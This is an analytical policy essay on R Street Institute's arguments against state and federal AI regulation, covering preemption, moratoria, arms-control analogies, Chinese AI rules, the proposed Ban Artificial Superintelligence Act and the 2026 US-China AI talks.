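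Bradford's explanation partly supports R Street's argument. If fragmented markets kept European companies small, Americans have good reason to worry about 50 different sets of state rules. But the EU wrote the AI Act partly to prevent such fragmentation. Heather told the committee that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately, and he offered this as a lesson for Congress. Anyone who accepts that lesson has a stronger case against a patchwork of state laws but a weaker one against a single set of rules for a whole continent, even a strict set. The comparison with Europe is also limited because European companies deal with 24 official languages and separate national capital markets, which state AI laws would not recreate in America.

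The Brussels Effect is also a doubtful reason to expect a Chinese lead, because the AI Act applies to both American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, with fines of up to 7% of global sales. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that European governments now share some of Thierer's concerns. The delay also means that nobody can yet measure what those duties cost.

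### The moratorium

R Street first proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024 as its answer to the patchwork of state laws. This temporary ban on new AI regulation would give companies room to grow and lawmakers time to study the technology. A year later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium into the Republican budget bill. The committee already had R Street's comments, but that does not show it got the idea from R Street.

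R Street wanted to pause new AI rules at the federal, state and local levels and leave existing laws in force. The House version of the pause applied only to states and localities, but it would also have stopped them from enforcing AI laws they had already passed. Thierer supported it anyway at the May hearing.

Thierer told the subcommittee that existing law, including civil rights law, would still protect consumers. Kak replied that some harms cannot be put right afterward. She described Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. If general laws were enough, she said, companies would not still be selling similar products. This is a serious objection to relying on rules that apply only after harm has occurred. Thierer can show that existing law applies to AI companies, but he also needs to show that it deters them. He and Frazier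 had already conceded that such cases "rightfully" alarmed the public.

Thierer cited two precedents for a moratorium, but only one restrained the states. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped them from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, while a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight restricted federal regulators. At the September hearing, the law professor Neil Richards said he could think of no case in which Congress had overridden state laws without replacing them.

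Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and in the summer of 2025 the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

### What R Street would accept

Thierer returned to Congress on September 18 with a more detailed plan. He still thought a moratorium could work, but he also explained how Congress could write a preemption law, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. His plan relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing and standards body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had three parts:

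- **Frontier models:** Congress would override state rules, and NIST and CAISI would oversee safety and security, with more authority and money if needed.
- **Discrimination:** Congress would override state requirements for audits and impact assessments, but states could still punish harmful uses under general laws.
- **Other issues:** NIST and CAISI would run a working group to help federal and state officials agree on standards and definitions, including for child safety.

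Thierer also said Congress could consider new transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules." States would keep control of how police, schools and election officials use AI.

This is much more regulation than R Street's rhetoric suggests. If a federal transparency rule would not lose America its lead over China, the same rule in California probably wouldn't either. Frazier made a similar point about SB 53, which he called the "least bad" state bill on AI development. He liked its disclosure and whistleblower provisions but wanted Congress to enact them. The danger must then come mainly from many states acting at once, and by the end of 2025 very few had passed laws on frontier models.

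Thierer's trust in CAISI is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 essay, in which he and Chilson argued that no single agency could gather the expertise to govern AI. In September 2025, he told Congress that federal officials had technical knowledge and classified information that the states lacked. He could reply that CAISI would deal only with frontier models and would not issue licenses. But he did not say whether it could delay a release, and that power would matter most to a developer in a hurry. Representative Zoe Lofgren raised the more practical problem that the administration's cuts had "eviscerated" NIST.

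Richards, the strongest critic at the September hearing, argued that state laws on data breaches and privacy had helped Silicon Valley by making people willing to trust companies with their credit card numbers. Thierer answered that nobody would want 50 FDAs or 50 aviation agencies. But in both fields Congress created a federal regulator that approves products in advance, which is the model Thierer rejects for AI.

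The two men disagreed mainly about when the states should lose their power to regulate AI. When Representative Ted Lieu asked Richards how a company could release one model if 17 states demanded different tests, he admitted that it would be very challenging and said he would welcome a sensible federal law that overrode state ones. But he wanted the states to keep their power until Congress had put something in its place. Frazier and Thierer had written in May that the details of any federal rules were "secondary" to taking that power away from the states.

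### The bargain R Street refused

Congress did not settle the matter that fall. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Thierer had suggested in September that the department might look into such cases, but that does not prove he influenced the order. An executive order cannot override state law as an act of Congress can.

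By June 2026, reporters were describing a possible deal in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in return for some preemption of state AI laws. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, Josh Withrow and Thierer urged everyone to refuse it. One of the bills, the Kids Online Safety Act, would make platforms responsible for content that might cause anxiety or depression in minors. Another would make app stores check every user's age. Withrow and Thierer consider both unconstitutional. They also expected "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state rules in place and add federal ones.

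R Street would have given up a lot for very little on those terms, so its refusal makes sense. Thierer had told Congress that a patchwork of state laws would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" in the race with China. Yet he and Withrow wrote that preemption was not worth a package of unconstitutional, privacy-invading bills, so R Street puts avoiding such bills ahead of ending the patchwork.

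## Whether China would hold back too: pauses, treaties and Chinese regulation

R Street's argument depends on the claim that China would not match American restraint. If China slowed down whenever the United States did, American rules could not hand it the lead. Thierer argued for that claim in a study about weapons and catastrophic risk, published a year and a half before DeepSeek released R1.

### The 2023 study

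In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) called such pauses futile because many countries would never give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing. He noted that on the day the letter came out, the British government published an AI plan meant "to turbocharge growth."

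Thierer also argues that countries refuse treaties or break them. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. More than 30 countries never signed the 1997 treaty against land mines, including China, Russia and the United States. The United States has also opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. These cases show that major powers prefer not to bind themselves, but one of the holdouts is the country whose restraint is in question.

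Third, he argues that controls on AI would be harder to enforce than nuclear controls, because uranium is hard to get and has few uses, while data and computing power are widely available and have many legitimate uses. Thierer mainly targets the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that some technologies might be dangerous enough to justify worldwide surveillance. Thierer asks who would pay for such a system and run it. He doubts that every government would let an outside body watch its laboratories in real time, and he warns that the system could become a tool of repression.

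This argument is persuasive against monitoring all AI research. It is weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of specialized chips in a few very large data centers. Thierer writes that slowing the most powerful systems comes down to regulating computing power. Inspecting known data centers would be intrusive, but far less so than watching every scientist. But the limit would become less effective over time as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

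### The Biological Weapons Convention

Thierer's strongest example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly developed such weapons on a massive scale. The United States had renounced its own offensive program in 1969, so its main rival did not match its restraint.

The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons program inside Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak but could not prove it, and they learned how large the program was only after senior scientists began to defect in 1989.

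But the convention gave nobody the power to inspect. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Thierer concedes that the convention lacks any real enforcement mechanism. The case therefore shows that a rival may break a treaty when nobody can check compliance, which is a narrower lesson than the one he draws.

Arms control has worked better with inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites while they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2019 over a Russian missile, but inspections had ended in 2001. Thierer reports that the world's nuclear arsenal fell from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to under 14,000. He credits international efforts with part of the drop and says the cost of the weapons also mattered.

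An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a missile treaty but easier than a ban on germ weapons. A frontier data center is easier to find than a germ laboratory because it is huge and uses a lot of electricity. But an inspector can't tell by looking whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one for customers, just as a fermentation tank can produce either a vaccine or a weapon. A treaty would need some technical way to check what the chips are doing. AI is also worth far more to a major power than anthrax was, so the temptation to cheat would be greater. Thierer's distrust is reasonable until someone shows that such checks work against a state determined to evade them.

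### What Thierer would do instead

Thierer thinks governments should take some action, and he even accepts that autonomous weapons may require some precautionary regulation. His first recommendation is constant communication between governments, companies and researchers, modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. He admits that this sounds "clichéd and unsatisfying," but argues that it builds trust and gives countries a chance to back down.

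He also favors "soft law," meaning informal norms, technical standards and codes of conduct. He suggests that a body loosely modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could promote voluntary audits and award seals of approval. Where the UN is deadlocked, he would rely on small groups of countries, such as Digital Nations (ten governments that share advice on technology) and the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States).

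China belongs to neither group. The two groups may produce good standards among friendly countries, but they cannot get China to hold back. Thierer's one example that included China is a call to action on military AI, which more than 60 countries endorsed in February 2023. By his own account, it won wide support because it left each country free to interpret it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

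In September 2026 R Street applied these views to an actual bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists five main provisions:

- **Ban:** Nobody could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The term covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.
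- **Pause:** Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal regulator was running and had set up rules and a review process.
- **New department:** A cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.
- **Penalties:** Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."
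- **Foreign policy:** The United States would seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

The definition requires only that an AI match people, not far surpass them, so the ban could apply to commercial products quite soon, if it doesn't already.

In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman object first to how much control the government would gain. They also warn of damage to competitiveness and national security, and call the pause "indeterminate."

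Sanders and Casar want other countries to stop too, so their foreign policy provision addresses part of R Street's usual objection. Thierer and Thielman say the provision might imply restrictions on countries that keep building outside an international framework. Thierer gives a fuller reply in his 2023 study, where he argues that rivals would refuse to sign an agreement or would cheat on it.

A simpler objection is about timing. As the summary describes them, the ban and the pause do not depend on what any other country does, while the agreements are only a goal. American negotiators would be asking China to stop after the United States already had, with less left to offer in return. The United States could avoid this problem by pausing only once China had agreed to a pause that inspectors could check. R Street would then have to argue that no such deal is possible, which is harder to prove.

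### What Beijing requires of its own developers

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does, with rules that apply before any harm occurs. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public chatbots that can do the same have also needed a security assessment. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata. The chatbot rules come close to the licensing that Thierer opposes in the United States.

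Much of China's AI regulation is political censorship. The 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and ensure that a model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Other provisions, such as those on privacy and discrimination, resemble Western consumer protection. But these rules do not require developers to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Stopping a chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre burdens its developer but does not reduce those risks, so censorship is not a restraint comparable to an American rule on frontier safety.

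Beijing has also tightened its rules when the economy was strong and loosened them when it was weak. Regulators wrote the algorithm rules during a broad crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020, when the economy was recovering strongly. By 2023 growth was disappointing and ChatGPT had put American companies visibly ahead. That April, a draft of the chatbot rules would have required developers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version in July required only effective steps to improve it, and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public. The government put a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. The labeling rules took effect after DeepSeek's success.

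This history supports Thierer's expectation that Beijing will not let safety rules set China back much. But it counts against his view of ex ante rules, because China closed most of the gap while requiring advance approval for public chatbots. Such rules do not always stop a country from catching up, at least when they leave research alone.

China's statements on frontier AI safety go further than its requirements. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and a government-backed framework in 2024 listed loss of human control as a danger. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. In February 2025, China signed the Paris AI summit's statement, which the United States refused to sign.

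The conduct of Chinese companies is less reassuring. Zhipu let anyone download a model whose reported hacking skills were close to those that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. This is the best recent evidence for Thierer's claim, because a Chinese company did not match an American company's restraint.

### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits that fall. Before the first, at the White House on September 24, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Xi nevertheless urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports. In public, Trump was the one who resisted restraint. Xi gave up little by making this appeal, since a country that is behind gains when the country ahead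 slows down.

The two governments then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

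Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they both favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

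Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. In AsiaOne's report, Bessent does not mention a session of the AI dialogue.

These results look a lot like what Thierer recommended in 2023, with a hotline, continued talks and a loose norm. China will evidently accept a limit if it gives up little and has its own reasons to want it. Nobody learned whether China would accept a limit that made it give up more, because Trump did not want one either.

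### Rules that pay off whatever China does

Even if China never holds back, it doesn't follow that the United States should reject every rule, Sunstein (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the China Question*. Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar who, under President Obama, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He begins with air pollution. It would make no sense, he argues, for the United States to go without a Clean Air Act until China passes one, because cleaner air benefits Americans whatever China does.

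AI companies are already subject to American law on fraud, libel and antitrust, and few people would suspend those laws until China adopted similar ones. Sunstein thinks an AI commission could build on them, for example to protect property rights and cybersecurity. Whether such a commission is a good idea would depend little on what China does.

This argument works best for rules against local harm, such as a chatbot that endangers children or software that discriminates in hiring. Such rules protect people in the United States and can also bind Chinese companies that sell there. R Street accepts much of this when it defends existing consumer protection and civil rights law. It disagrees with Sunstein mainly over new duties that apply before any harm occurs, and the case against those has to rest mainly on their costs and benefits at home.

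Rules on frontier safety are a mixed case. Testing an American model before release can prevent attacks on American networks, but the benefit shrinks once attackers can download an equally capable Chinese model. If China is five months behind, a rule that keeps a dangerous capability off the market delays attackers by about five months. That delay can still help if defenders use it to fix their software. A rule requiring developers to protect their models from theft might even preserve the American lead.

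The China argument is strongest against outright pauses. If the United States stopped alone for long enough, China could take the lead and build the systems the pause was meant to prevent. China might slow down too if it had less to distill from American models, but few people would want to risk the lead on that. In a comment on Sunstein's essay, Matt Reardon argues that the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to guard against existential risk, and that these rules, unlike pollution laws, directly affect the race.

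R Street's best reply to Sunstein is that losing the lead in AI would itself harm Americans. In a 2023 study, Thierer calls this "risk substitution," where a policy removes one danger but exposes the same people to another. A country that freezes its own AI capabilities may face a hostile state with more advanced ones. Sunstein would support an AI commission only if it did not stifle desirable innovation or endanger US interests, so he and R Street consider the same effects but disagree about how large they are.

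The strength of R Street's argument against a rule depends on how much the rule would raise the chance of losing the lead. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that losing it would cost Americans $5 trillion. A pause that raised the chance by 50 percentage points would have an expected cost of $2.5 trillion, so it would have to prevent enormous harm to be justified. A child safety rule that raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point would have an expected cost of $5 billion, which its benefits might well exceed. To make its case against rules like the second, R Street would have to show that, individually or together, they slow frontier developers enough to raise the chance by much more than that.
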